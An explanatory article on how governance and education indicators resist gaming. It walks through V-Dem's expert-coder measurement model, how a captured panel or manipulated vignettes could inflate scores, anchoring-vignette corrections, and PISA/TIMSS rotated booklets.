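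The last problem is that outcome data can be falsified. Kar and colleagues cite a 2013 study by the economist Esther Duflo and others, which examined the pollution figures that factories reported through environmental audits. The reported emissions clustered just below the legal limit and had very little to do with actual emissions. Officials in some countries have also overstated vaccination rates and economic growth. Laws would be harder to falsify, because anyone can look up the statute.

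### How V-Dem handles the choice

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, collects indicators of both rules and practice. When it has both for the same topic, its indices rely mainly on practice. In *V-Dem Methodology v16*, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) justify this on grounds of accuracy, because they want to show the "real situation on the ground". The choice also protects the indices against gaming, but as a side effect.

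V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index shows how this works. It has five components, each on a scale from 0 to 1: elected officials ($O$), suffrage ($S$), clean elections ($C$), freedom of association ($A$) and freedom of expression ($X$). V-Dem combines them as follows:

$$\text{Index} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(O \times S \times C \times A \times X) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{O}{8} + \tfrac{S}{8} + \tfrac{C}{4} + \tfrac{A}{4} + \tfrac{X}{4}\right)$$

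A country can score well on elected officials and suffrage by meeting formal criteria, so the second half of the formula gives these two components half the weight of the other three. The first half multiplies all five, so a low score on any of them lowers the product.

A country could fill every office by election and let all adults vote, but score only 0.2 on each of the other three components because it rigs the count, bans parties and censors the press. The product would be 0.008 and the weighted average 0.40, so the index would be only about 0.20 despite the country's formal institutions. If the country raised those three components to 0.8, the index would rise to about 0.68.

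Coppedge and colleagues report that other reasonable formulas give very similar results, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.99, because countries that do well on one component usually do well on the rest. A government that improves only its formal institutions doesn't fit this pattern, so its score depends more on the choice of formula than those correlations suggest.

One drawback of measuring practice is that someone has to judge whether an election was clean. Coppedge and colleagues argue that a secretive government can hide its economic output, but it can't hide that it held an election or completely hide what it did to tilt the result. Still, V-Dem depends on thousands of country experts for these judgements, and some political scientists would prefer measures that leave less room for opinion.

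### Three questions to ask of any indicator

To judge how easily an indicator can be gamed, it is more useful to ask who controls the measured act, who records it, and how hard it is to change the number than to ask whether the indicator measures a rule or an outcome. An indicator is fairly safe if the easiest way to raise the score is to make the real improvement.

| Indicator | Who controls the act? | Who records it? | Cheapest way to improve the figure |
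|---|---|---|---|
| Days the law allows for a construction permit | The government | Outside experts who read the law | Amend the law and leave the permit office as it is |
| Days that firms report waiting for a permit | Permit officials in many towns | Interviewers whom the government does not employ | Stop checking the plans |
| Emissions that factories report through audits | The factories | The factories and their auditors | Write down a lower number |

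The emissions figure is an outcome, but it is the easiest of the three to fake because the factories both control how much they pollute and help to record it. If inspectors whom the factories neither chose nor paid took the readings on unannounced visits, the easiest way to improve the figure might be to cut pollution.

An independent recorder is not enough for the permit survey, because firms could truthfully report faster permits after a government stopped checking building plans. The producer could add a second outcome, such as the share of new buildings that pass a random safety inspection, so that this government would gain points for speed but lose them for safety. Better recording would not help with the legal time limit, since the experts already report the law correctly.

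## Does it help to have several independent experts rate each country?

A panel of independent experts protects an index against one careless or dishonest rater, but much less against a bias that most of the panel shares. V-Dem is a good case for studying this because it publishes the statistical model it uses to combine its experts' ratings.

### Who rates a country

V-Dem recruits country specialists, called expert coders, to rate each country on fixed scales. It groups its questions into surveys on themes such as elections, the media and the judiciary. Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem aims for at least five coders on every question for every year, and that it recruited an average of 5.1 per survey in each country for the 2026 edition. Few specialists know more than three or four themes well, so V-Dem has used an average of 38 coders per country over the years. They work alone,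 without seeing each other's answers.

V-Dem aims for at least three of the five coders on a survey to be nationals or permanent residents of the country, to avoid a Western bias. It makes exceptions where local experts would be in danger or where few are independent of the regime. It turns down candidates who have, or once had, close ties to a political party, senior officials or a politically affiliated think tank. If it can't find impartial experts, it tries to recruit people with differing political views.

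The nationality rule means that three of the five coders, a majority, come from the country being rated, and local coders are the people a government can most easily threaten or reward. V-Dem found in tests that coders rate their own country more harshly than foreigners do, and some nationals live abroad. Still, a government might be able to control most of a panel without reaching anyone outside its borders.

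A government that wanted to pressure V-Dem's coders would first have to find out who they are. V-Dem never publishes their names and neither confirms nor denies that a particular person has taken part. Coppedge and colleagues say this is partly because coders and their relatives could be in danger in repressive countries, and because it is hard to predict which countries will become repressive. They also say that international bodies use the data in ways that can affect a country's status, which gives some governments an incentive to try to influence the ratings. Indian officials had files that named contributors to the Democracy Index, but they would have had to guess who V-Dem's coders were.

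It is easier to guess who the experts are in a small country, where only a few people may write about the courts and V-Dem sometimes has to ask one expert to answer every survey. A government could also put forward its own people, since V-Dem often advertised for coders online from 2019 to 2025 and existing coders can recommend new ones. The main safeguard against this is screening for political ties, but outsiders can't check how well the screening works because the coders' names are secret.

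V-Dem also publishes each coder's ratings under an anonymous number. Researchers need these data to test the model. But a government that had pressured three coders could use the same data to see whether three sets of ratings had gone up.

### From five opinions to one score

V-Dem asks its coders how free a country is from political killings. A coder answers 0 if the state kills opponents systematically, 1 if it does so frequently, 2 if occasionally, 3 if in a few isolated cases and 4 if never. Two coders who know the same facts may still choose different answers, because one may consider killings "occasional" that the other considers "isolated cases". This problem, in which people apply different standards to the same answer scale, is called differential item functioning.

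A plain average doesn't account for such differences, and it weights a careless coder's ratings as heavily as a careful one's. V-Dem instead uses a measurement model, which statistically combines several coders' ratings into one estimate with stated uncertainty. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full.

**Perception.** The model assumes that the country has a true value on a continuous scale, which nobody can observe directly, and that each coder perceives it with some error:

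$$\tilde{y}_r = z + e_r$$

Here $z$ is the true value, $\tilde{y}_r$ is the value coder $r$ perceives, and $e_r$ is the coder's error. The typical size of that error, $\sigma_r$, is small for a reliable coder.

Each coder then uses thresholds to convert the perceived value into a rating. A scale from 0 to 4 has four thresholds, $\tau_{r,1}$ to $\tau_{r,4}$. The coder answers 0 if the perceived value is below the first threshold, 1 if it is between the first and second, and so on. A strict coder has high thresholds, so a country must do better to earn the same rating.

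**Probability of each rating.** Together, these assumptions give the probability that coder $r$ will choose rating $k$:

$$\Pr(\text{rating}=k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k+1}-z}{\sigma_r}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k}-z}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\tau_{r,0}$ is minus infinity and $\tau_{r,5}$ is plus infinity. Suppose a country's true value is −1 and a coder's thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. With a typical error of 1, the coder has a 38% chance of answering 1, a 31% chance of answering 0, a 24% chance of answering 2 and a less than 1% chance of answering 4. If the typical error is 0.5, the chance of a 1 rises to 68%. If the error stays at 1 but all four thresholds are half a unit higher, the most likely answer becomes 0, at 50%.

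V-Dem uses a statistical model to estimate each coder's thresholds and reliability from the pattern of agreement among coders over many years. The less closely a coder's ratings rise and fall with those of colleagues, the larger the coder's estimated error. V-Dem also assumes that coders rating the same country have fairly similar thresholds. It links countries through coders who rate a second country and through invented cases rated by coders from many countries.

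V-Dem's model starts from a rough estimate of where each country stands, then weights the coders by reliability. To get this estimate, V-Dem asks coders to state their confidence in each rating on a scale up to 100, averages the ratings weighted by confidence, and puts the result on the same scale as $z$. When Pemstein and colleagues instead started every country at the world average, the model pulled the Netherlands' score for political killings towards the middle. The score even fell in 2013 and 2014, the only period in which all the coders agreed that there were no political killings.

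The final estimate combines the starting estimate $m$ with what the coders perceived:

$$\hat{z} = \frac{m + \sum_r \beta_r \tilde{y}_r}{1 + \sum_r \beta_r}, \qquad \beta_r = \frac{1}{\sigma_r}$$

A more reliable coder has a higher $\beta$, and their ratings get more weight. The starting estimate gets about as much weight as one coder of ordinary reliability, whose $\beta$ is 1.

The Dutch ratings also show the model's advantage over plain averages. The averages had such wide margins of error that the range for the years of Nazi occupation overlapped with the range for every other period. The model's estimates for the occupation were clearly lower than for any other period.

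### One dishonest coder, or three

A simplified calculation shows how dishonest ratings affect the formula's result. It assumes that one step on the answer scale equals one unit of $z$, that all coders use the same thresholds, and that each coder perceives a value in the middle of the chosen category. These assumptions allow the score to stay on the 0 to 4 scale. The ratings and $\beta$ values below are invented, so the results are inferences from the published formula, not output from V-Dem's software.

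Suppose five honest experts rate a country's freedom from political killings at 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1. The government then gains control of one or more of these ratings by bribing or threatening experts, or by planting its own.

| Case | Ratings | Mean | Median | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| One coder always answers 4 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.4 |
| One honest coder switches to 4 in the latest year | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
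| Three coders switch to 4 in the latest year | 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Three coders have inflated together for years | 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 2.8 | 4 | 3.4 |

A coder who answers 4 every year, whatever happens in the country, gives the model no information about it. If the model lowers this coder's $\beta$ to 0.1, the starting estimate is 1.8 and the final score is (1.8 + 5 + 0.4) / 5.1, or 1.41. (This follows the formula as Pemstein and colleagues print it. Since $\beta$ is one divided by the typical error, the standard weight would be $\beta^2$, which would bring the score down to 1.37.)

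The score does not return all the way to 1.2, because the starting estimate still includes the false rating at full weight. A captured coder can increase this effect by claiming to be certain. If that coder states a confidence of 100 and the others state 60, the starting estimate rises from 1.8 to 2.06 and the final score from 1.41 to 1.46. The gain is small, but the coder faces no penalty for claiming certainty, and honest experts on a secretive country have good reason to state lower confidence.

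The model can detect an unresponsive coder only if conditions in the country changed. V-Dem treats any stretch of years in which none of a country's coders changes a rating as a single observation, so that decades of identical ratings don't make the coders look more reliable than they are. But in a country where nothing changes, there is little evidence that the coder who always answers 4 is any worse than the others. If the model lowered this coder's $\beta$ only to 0.6, the score would be 1.64.

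An expert who rates honestly for years and inflates only the latest rating does more damage. The model gives this expert full weight because of the long record, and one odd year hardly changes that weight, so the model's estimate is 1.8, the same as the mean. Governments and newspapers also care most about the latest year. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge that the model "largely assumes away" systematic bias beyond differences in thresholds.

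Once the government has captured three of the five coders, no method gives a good answer. The median, which a single false rating did not change, rises to 4. The mean and the model both give 2.8 if the three began inflating their ratings only recently. If they have inflated their ratings for years while moving up and down together, the model may estimate that they are reliable and the two honest coders are not. With a $\beta$ of 1.5 for each captured coder and 0.5 for each honest one, the model's score is 3.35, worse than the plain mean. If all five answered 4, V-Dem's published uncertainty interval would look the same as it does for an honest panel that agrees.

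As in B-READY, the median protects the score only if the captured experts are a minority. V-Dem's model also corrects for how strict each coder is and uses more of the information in honest ratings, which reduces error. But it resists deliberate inflation better than the mean does only when the dishonest coder is clumsy.

The number of coders matters under any of these methods. Pemstein and colleagues note that one coder's change of mind has a larger effect when a question has three other coders than when it has five. If the coder's rating goes from 1 to 4, the mean rises by 0.75 with three others and by 0.5 with five. A government may also be able to increase a friendly coder's influence without recruiting anyone, by frightening a critical coder into giving up.

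### How many people would a government have to reach?

A government that sways the experts on one question changes V-Dem's main index, the Electoral Democracy Index, very little. The index's scores for clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression each draw on six to nine questions answered by experts, according to Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). To change the index much, a government would have to influence the answers to many specific questions, probably from different experts on each theme.

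Under the index formula in the previous section, a country scores about 0.31 if it has perfect scores for elected officials and suffrage and 0.4 for each of those other three components. If captured coders raised freedom of expression alone to 0.8, the index would rise only to 0.39. To reach the 0.68 of the earlier example, the government would have to capture enough coders to raise all three. The division into themes therefore makes the index harder to game and makes it more likely that someone will reveal the scheme.

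Small exaggerations on many questions would be safer for the government than a few large ones, because honest coders already disagree a good deal. Little and Meng found in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the typical spread between V-Dem coders who answer the same question is 20 to 25% of the scale, or 0.8 to 1 point on a scale from 0 to 4. If three coders each added one point, their scores would stay within the range of ordinary disagreement, but the mean would still rise by 0.6.

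V-Dem checks for suspicious ratings after each yearly update. Since the 2023 edition, it has compared each coder's new ratings with those predicted from the coder's past behaviour and the other coders' current ratings. It also looks for coders who give the same answer to many questions while their colleagues' answers vary, and for sudden jumps across the board in the latest year. This last check directly addresses the coder who switches to 4.

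But V-Dem rarely acts on these checks. It strongly presumes that its coders are right, and examines only the most extreme cases, typically less than 1% of the 1,200 to 1,700 coders active in an update. It then looks for events, such as a coup or a rapid transition, that could explain the ratings. In ten years it has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen coders out of 5,000.

Coppedge and colleagues attribute the problem in those cases to coders not taking the work seriously, so the number is little evidence of how often governments have influenced coders. Ratings alone could rarely show such influence, because a real improvement and a captured coder can produce the same jump. Comparing a coder with the others also becomes less useful as more of them are captured, because their false ratings shift the norm.

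V-Dem has good reason not to remove coders whenever they disagree with the majority. Doing so would undermine the independence that makes a panel useful, and if most of a panel were compromised, it might remove the only honest coders.

### Can honest experts all be wrong together?

Experts can share a bias even when no government is influencing them. Little and Meng argue that this may have happened worldwide. V-Dem and Freedom House, which both depend on experts' judgement, show a modest decline in average democracy over the past decade. Little and Meng looked for the same decline in indicators that require little or no judgement, such as whether the ruling party lost an election, and mostly did not find it.

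Ruling parties and leaders have lost office at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times and seriously tried to stay on in 60 of those cases, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press is mixed. The number of journalists in jail has risen since about 2000, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

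Little and Meng offer two explanations, which could both be true. Leaders may have turned to subtler methods that only an expert would recognise. Or the experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they read far more about democratic decline than they used to. In the second case, every coder's ratings move for a reason that has nothing to do with the country:

$$\Delta\,\text{average score} = \Delta\,\text{true level} + \Delta\,\text{shared bias}$$

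V-Dem's model can't separate the two terms on the right, because it assumes that each coder's standards stay the same over time. Little and Meng think the bias probably explains part of the gap, though they don't claim to have proved that it exists. They also think that those who say democracy is in decline should have to provide better evidence.

Knutsen and colleagues, who include several of V-Dem's leaders, reply that Little and Meng measured something else. Among country-years that score at least 0.4 on the Electoral Democracy Index, the correlation between that index and Little and Meng's combined index is only 0.16. Many recent leaders have won office fairly and then weakened the courts, the press and civil society, and a count of lost elections does not capture this. On V-Dem's index, 32 countries clearly declined between 2012 and 2022 and 11 clearly improved.

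This objection has some merit. Three of the twelve parts of Little and Meng's index record whether the constitution contains rules on term limits, succession and dismissal, so they share the weakness of rule indicators described in the previous section. Little and Meng also say that their index should not replace existing ones for judging individual countries. But the objection does not show that the experts are unbiased. If only expert judgement can detect the decline, indicators that avoid such judgement can neither confirm the decline nor rule it out.

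Knutsen and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that pessimism has much effect. Coders answer narrow questions, with written definitions for each answer, rather than rating "democracy" as a whole, and most of them know the country from the inside. If only a few became gloomier, the model would probably reduce their weight. The researchers' own tests found no sign of growing pessimism in the ratings. They concede that the model probably couldn't adjust if all the coders on a country became stricter in unison. The two sides therefore agree on the weakness that matters most for gaming, but disagree about whether honest pessimism has skewed the ratings in this way.

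### An experiment on V-Dem's own coders

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They invited the 1,681 coders who had worked on the 2024 update to take a short extra survey, and 334 did. Of these, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Those who were gloomier about the world were also gloomier about the country they knew best. But the influence could run in either direction, since an expert who has watched one country decline may assume that others have too.

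The researchers randomized the order of the questions to test whether pessimism about the world makes coders more pessimistic about a country. About half the coders had to think about global democracy before judging the trend in their own country, and the rest judged their own country first. Everyone also judged the trend in local restaurant quality, which should be unrelated to democracy. On the scale below, 0 means a substantial decline, 0.5 no change and 1 a substantial improvement.

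| Trend over the past decade | Own country first | Global question first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in the coder's country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality in the coder's country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The difference for democracy is about a sixth of the distance between two neighbouring answers, and it could easily be due to chance. The difference for restaurants is larger and statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can separate global trends from their own subject even when their general mood changes. A sceptic could reply that a question about world politics changed experts' opinion of restaurants, and that the uncertainty intervals for the two differences overlap too much for the experiment to show that democracy ratings are more resistant.

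The treatment was also mild. Most coders were already pessimistic, so a single reminder may have added little to years of bad news. The experiment measured the coders' general impressions after they had submitted their V-Dem ratings.

Marquardt and colleagues had to rely on correlations to study the ratings themselves. They measured how each coder's ratings had changed between 2012 and 2023, on a scale where −1 is a fall from the top answer to the bottom and 1 is the reverse. On the questions used in V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, the coders most optimistic about past global trends had changes only 0.09 higher than the most pessimistic. The difference was 0.16 for optimism about the coder's own country. In a simulation, the typical predicted change was −0.03 for coders as pessimistic as the real ones and 0.04 for coders as optimistic as the real ones were pessimistic.

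This makes it unlikely that pessimism alone produced the large declines that V-Dem reports for some countries. It is less reassuring about the worldwide average, which has fallen so little that a shared bias of a few hundredths could matter. The team included V-Dem's own researchers, but it registered most of its analyses in advance and consulted Little on which questions were most open to bias.

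Marquardt and colleagues studied a mood that might affect coders everywhere, usually by lowering scores. A government that captured its own country's coders would raise only that country's scores, and the coders would know their answers were false. Asking experts about world democracy can't show how they behave when someone threatens their jobs. The closest test would compare coders inside a country with those beyond its government's reach, before and after the government had a new reason to care about its score. If only the ratings from inside rose, V-Dem would have grounds for suspicion, although the local coders might have noticed a real improvement first.

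## How can experts in different countries be put on one scale?

V-Dem asks experts whether a country's authorities respect freedom from political killings. If five experts on one country and five on another all answer 2, "somewhat respected", the two countries may be equally safe for the opposition, or one panel may be stricter and its country the safer one. As Pemstein and colleagues put it, Mary's "somewhat" may be Bob's "mostly". This is differential item functioning again, but between whole panels.

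The historians who rate countries before 1900 for V-Dem also rated the years 1900 to 1920, which other coders had covered. Many of the historians gave those years higher marks than the other coders did. Pemstein and colleagues think the historians had lower standards because most countries were less free before 1900.

V-Dem could see this difference only because both groups had rated the same years. Most of its coders rate a single country. In its measurement model, the chance of each rating depends on the distance between the country's true value $z$ and the coder's thresholds $\tau$, which stays the same if both rise by any amount $a$:

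$$(\tau_{r,k} + a) - (z + a) = \tau_{r,k} - z$$

If a country were better by $a$ and its coders were all stricter by $a$, its ratings would be exactly the same. The years rated by coders for the same country usually overlap for more than a century, so V-Dem can tell which coders are stricter than the others. But it can't tell whether the whole panel is strict unless some of them also rate something that coders outside the panel rate.

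### Experts who rate more than one country

A bridge coder rates a second country over many years. Suppose the local coders in countries A and B both give their own country a 2, and a bridge coder gives A a 2 and B a 3. She agrees with A's coders but rates B higher than B's coders do, so B's coders are probably strict and B probably deserves a higher rating than A. V-Dem explains in a 2018 policy brief that her ratings also help to put colleagues who have rated only one of the two countries on the same scale.

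A coder who rates two countries can help compare them only if she applies the same standard to both. Pemstein and colleagues concede that a coder may use different thresholds for different countries, and that their model does not yet allow for this.

Coppedge and colleagues report about 600 bridge coders in one part of V-Dem's 2026 methodology and about 700 in another. The lower figure is 12% of V-Dem's experts. Bridge coders rate an average of 2.5 countries each. V-Dem used to encourage them to choose a country with a very different history, because coders who use the whole answer scale reveal more of their thresholds. It now asks them to choose countries that have few bridge coders.

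Lateral coders rate several countries for one date, usually 1 January 2012. About 350 experts have done this, for an average of 5.5 countries each and up to 14. Some lateral coders rated a country quite differently from its regular coders, which unexpectedly made its score jump in the one year they had rated. Since the 2020 edition, V-Dem has used lateral ratings to estimate how strict and reliable the coders are, but no longer counts them directly towards a country's score.

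Even with these links, Coppedge and colleagues say that bridge coding does not fully solve the problem, because too few experts know a second country well enough to rate it. Where links are scarce, V-Dem relies on its model's assumption that the average thresholds of a country's coders are close to the world average. The model also starts from an estimate that treats all coders' standards as the same, and the final score departs from that estimate only where the data support a difference. Depending on the question, one to three countries have no coder who links them to the rest of the world.

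### How much say do people have in China and Mexico?

Anchoring vignettes don't require experts who know two countries. Everyone rates the same invented cases, so any systematic difference in the answers should come from the raters' standards. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced the method for surveys of ordinary people.

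In 2002, researchers asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did, even though Mexicans had recently voted out their long-ruling party and nothing similar had happened in China.

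The respondents then answered the same question about five invented people who lacked clean drinking water. These ranged from Alison, who supported an opposition candidate likely to win on the issue, to Moses, who could not vote, felt that nobody in government cared and suffered in silence. King and colleagues recorded where each respondent's self-rating fell relative to the ratings they gave these five people, instead of using the self-rating alone. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below Moses's. After the correction, the Mexicans had more say than the Chinese.

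A simplified formula from the same paper shows how the order can reverse. It treats answers as points on a continuous scale and ignores errors of perception:

$$x = \frac{y - v_{\text{low}}}{v_{\text{high}} - v_{\text{low}}}$$

Here $y$ is the respondent's answer about herself, $v_{\text{low}}$ is her answer about Moses and $v_{\text{high}}$ is her answer about Alison. The result, $x$, is 0 for someone level with Moses and 1 for someone level with Alison. The two respondents below are invented.

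| Respondent | Own say | Moses | Alison | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Mexico | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.33 |
| In China | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The Chinese respondent rates his own say higher than the Mexican respondent rates hers, but he thinks that even Moses has "some say". The Mexican respondent thinks that Moses has no say and that she has a little more than Moses.

King and colleagues found the same reversal with a full statistical model that accounted for age, sex and education. The Chinese respondents came out 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans without vignettes and 0.36 below them with vignettes. In the model, this happened because the Chinese needed much less influence to move from "no say" to "little say". The samples came from only a few provinces, and nobody knows the true figures, so the study is better evidence that raw answers can mislead than of how large the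 difference was.

### When do vignettes work?

The correction depends on two assumptions. **Response consistency** means that people use the answer scale the same way for themselves as for the invented cases. It fails if, for instance, people who feel inferior to the invented characters demand more influence before saying that they themselves have "a lot of say". **Vignette equivalence** means that everyone understands the invented case the same way, apart from random error. King and colleagues found such a failure when they considered describing a healthy person as someone who could run 20 km. In interviews in sub-Saharan Africa, some people thought anyone who would run that far must be peculiar or even mentally ill, and therefore less healthy than someone who could manage only 5 km.

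Researchers can partly test equivalence by checking whether respondents rank the invented people in the intended order. In the comparison of China and Mexico, the model's estimates put all five in the expected order, although the model did not require it. But if everyone in one country thought all five had more say than people elsewhere did, the order would still be right and the correction would be wrong. In *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, King and Wand (2007) later developed further methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes.

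King and colleagues also tested the whole procedure against a physical measurement. They asked 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia how hard it was to recognise someone across a road, and gave a random half of them an eye test. The Chinese respondents had worse sight. On average, they saw at 6 metres what a person with normal vision sees at 10.8, compared with 8.0 for the Slovaks. The raw survey answers showed no difference between the countries, but after the vignette correction they rated Chinese sight as worse by 0.46 standard deviations (standard error 0.05).

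This is strong evidence that vignettes can reveal a real difference that uncorrected answers miss. It can't show that the correction was the right size, because the eye test and the survey used different scales. Eyesight is also an easy case, because respondents had little reason to give false answers about it and their answers could be compared with an objective test, which doesn't exist for judicial independence.

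Standards may also change over time. Zhou (2024), in *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?*, used vignettes in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States, and found that people in authoritarian countries tended to apply lower standards to political trust and government responsiveness. After a second survey in Beijing and Taipei, Zhou concluded that fast economic growth was a more likely cause of the lower standards than authoritarian rule. If so, vignette answers collected during a boom may be a poor guide to people's standards ten years later.

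### From citizens to V-Dem's experts

Each V-Dem vignette describes an invented country in an unnamed year, with enough detail to answer one survey question. In the first round, in 2015/16, 599 experts from 94 countries rated 116 vignettes for 31 questions. The next year V-Dem presented 224 vignettes for 66 questions to 1,400 experts from 174 countries, and it has since written vignettes for nearly every question that experts answer. It writes each vignette to fall near the boundary between two answers, where an expert's rating reveals most about their thresholds. After each update V-Dem looks for vignettes that experts rank inconsistently, and in 2018 it replaced about a fifth of them.

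Experts can decline to rate vignettes, though in some updates close to 80% of returning experts have taken part. Those who agree usually get vignettes for a random 20% of the questions they have answered.

For these experts, response consistency means judging their own country by the same standard as an invented one. V-Dem found that coders are harsher on their own country than foreigners are, which gives some reason to doubt that they are consistent. Vignettes will correct for this harshness if coders apply it to every country, but not if they apply it only to their own, perhaps because they know about abuses that foreigners never hear of.

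### Can a coder game the vignettes?

Vignettes can correct for differences in coders' standards but not for lying. A coder bribed by her government can rate every invented country honestly and then rate her own country two points too high. Her vignette answers make her standards look normal, so they give the model no basis for adjusting the false rating.

She could also do the reverse, by rating her own country honestly and the invented countries too harshly. The model would then classify her as a strict coder and adjust her ratings upward. Suppose she agrees with most coders that two invented countries deserve a 1 and a 3, and thinks her own deserves a 2. If she rates all three honestly, King and colleagues' formula puts her country halfway between the other two, at (2 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.5. If she marks the invented countries down to 0 and 2, her country moves to (2 − 0) / (2 − 0) = 1, level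 with the better one. This is the same result as if she had rated the invented countries honestly and her own country 3.

The effect on a panel is inferred from V-Dem's published formula, not taken from a documented case. The calculation below uses the previous section's simplifications. It assumes that five equally reliable coders rate a country whose honest rating is 2, and that one of them deliberately gives a rating that is off by one point.

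| What the dishonest coder does | Whose ratings the model adjusts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody's | 2.00 |
| Adds a point to her own country | Nobody's | 2.20 |
| Takes a point off the vignettes | Only hers | 2.17 |
| Takes a point off the vignettes | The whole panel's | 2.83 |

If the model adjusts only her ratings, the trick works slightly less well than an ordinary lie, because V-Dem's starting estimate uses the raw ratings and vignettes don't affect it. The larger danger is that her vignette answers also change the model's estimate of how strict her colleagues are. They have given the country the same ratings as she has for years, so if the model rates her as strict, it will rate them as strict too. The score of 2.83 is an upper limit, because V-Dem assumes that standards differ only moderately, which would make the adjustment smaller.

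Honest colleagues who rate vignettes for the same question would largely prevent this, because their answers would show that the panel's standards are normal. But if each of the other four coders gets vignettes for a random fifth of the questions, the chance that none of them rates any for a given question in a given year is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Vignettes from earlier years reduce the risk. V-Dem could reduce it further by giving all of a country's coders vignettes for the same questions.

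### When would a bridge coder expose it?

The best protection against this trick is a bridge coder who lives abroad, specialises in another country and has no reason to help the government. Suppose she gives the country a 2 every year, as the local coders do, and her ratings of her main country show that her standards are normal. The local coders then appear to have normal standards too, which contradicts their harsh vignette answers. V-Dem could look for coders who seem much stricter on vignettes than on real cases that foreign coders also rate. An honest coder might also show this pattern, for example after misreading a vignette, so it would be a reason to ask questions rather than proof of gaming.

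The same bridge coder would help correct some false ratings of the country itself. If the local coders had added a point every year, the model could treat the gap between their ratings and hers as leniency and correct for it. If they added a point only in the latest year, the model would still treat them as reliable because of their long record of honest ratings, and her lower rating would be only one of six.

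Bridge coders don't prevent gaming if the government controls them. Such a coder could rate her second country too harshly, which would have the same effect as harsh vignette answers. She would look strict compared with the honest coders there, so her ratings of her own country would be adjusted upward. A country's score is therefore harder to game if foreigners rate it as their second country than if its own experts rate other countries.

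Such ratings by foreigners are probably scarce. If V-Dem's 600 bridge coders rate 2.5 countries each, including their main one, they provide about 900 additional country ratings, or roughly five for each of the 182 countries V-Dem covers. These ratings are spread over more than a dozen themes, and a bridge coder may cover only one. Many combinations of country and theme may therefore have no foreign bridge coder.

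V-Dem is also studying questions in which experts say which of two cases ranks higher instead of scoring each one. Pemstein and colleagues are interested in this format because it is easier for experts and might let them compare countries they could not score. It would also make harsh vignette answers less useful, since a coder who only ranks cases has no answer scale to distort. She could still rank her own country above a freer one, but experts on both countries could contradict her.

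## How do PISA and TIMSS guard against coaching and hand-picked pupils?

International school tests avoid the problem of differing expert standards by giving pupils questions with right and wrong answers. The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, usually every three years. More than 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies took the 2025 test, according to the OECD. The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) tests pupils in their fourth and eighth years of school. A research association called the IEA has organised it every four years since 1995.

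A government could try to raise its score without improving its schools by training pupils on the questions that will come up, or by keeping weak pupils out of the test. PISA and TIMSS make coaching difficult and unrewarding, but they are less well protected against leaving pupils out. In the Spanish region of Catalonia, schools left out almost a quarter of the pupils chosen for PISA 2025.

### No pupil sees the whole test

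Both tests draw on a pool of questions much larger than one pupil could answer in a sitting. The producers keep many secret and reuse them in later editions, because they can measure a trend only if pupils in different years answer some of the same questions. They publish others as examples, such as a set about an offshore wind farm in OECD's *PISA 2025 Insights and interpretations* (2026).

Each pupil gets only part of the pool of items, in what are known as rotated booklets. In a hypothetical test with four blocks of items, A to D, where each pupil answers two blocks, there are six possible booklets. If 600 pupils get a booklet at random, about 100 answer each booklet and about 300 answer each block.

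| Booklet | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| A and B | 65% |
| A and C | 60% |
| A and D | 55% |
| B and C | 55% |
| B and D | 50% |
| C and D | 45% |

Pupils got 70% of block A right, 60% of B, 50% of C and 40% of D. The country's estimated result on the whole test is the average of the four, 55%, although no pupil answered more than half the test. The estimate is fair because the blocks were assigned at random, so the 300 pupils who answered block A should be about as able as the 300 who didn't.

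Comparing individual pupils takes more work, since a pupil with blocks C and D had a harder test than one with A and B. PISA and TIMSS use a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every item and the ability of every pupil on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the pupil's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. A pupil with an ability of 0 has a 73% chance on an easy item with a difficulty of −1 and a 27% chance on a hard one with a difficulty of 1. A pupil who gets half of the hard items right therefore has a higher estimated ability than one who gets half of the easy items right. The blocks that booklets share allow the model to put all the items on one scale.

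Newer versions of the tests also adjust their difficulty to the pupils taking them. In 2018, PISA's computer-based reading test began choosing harder or easier blocks based on a pupil's earlier answers. TIMSS 2023 gave more of the difficult booklets to countries expected to score high. Because stronger pupils see harder items, a plain average of the blocks no longer works, and the results depend more on the statistical model used to estimate scores.

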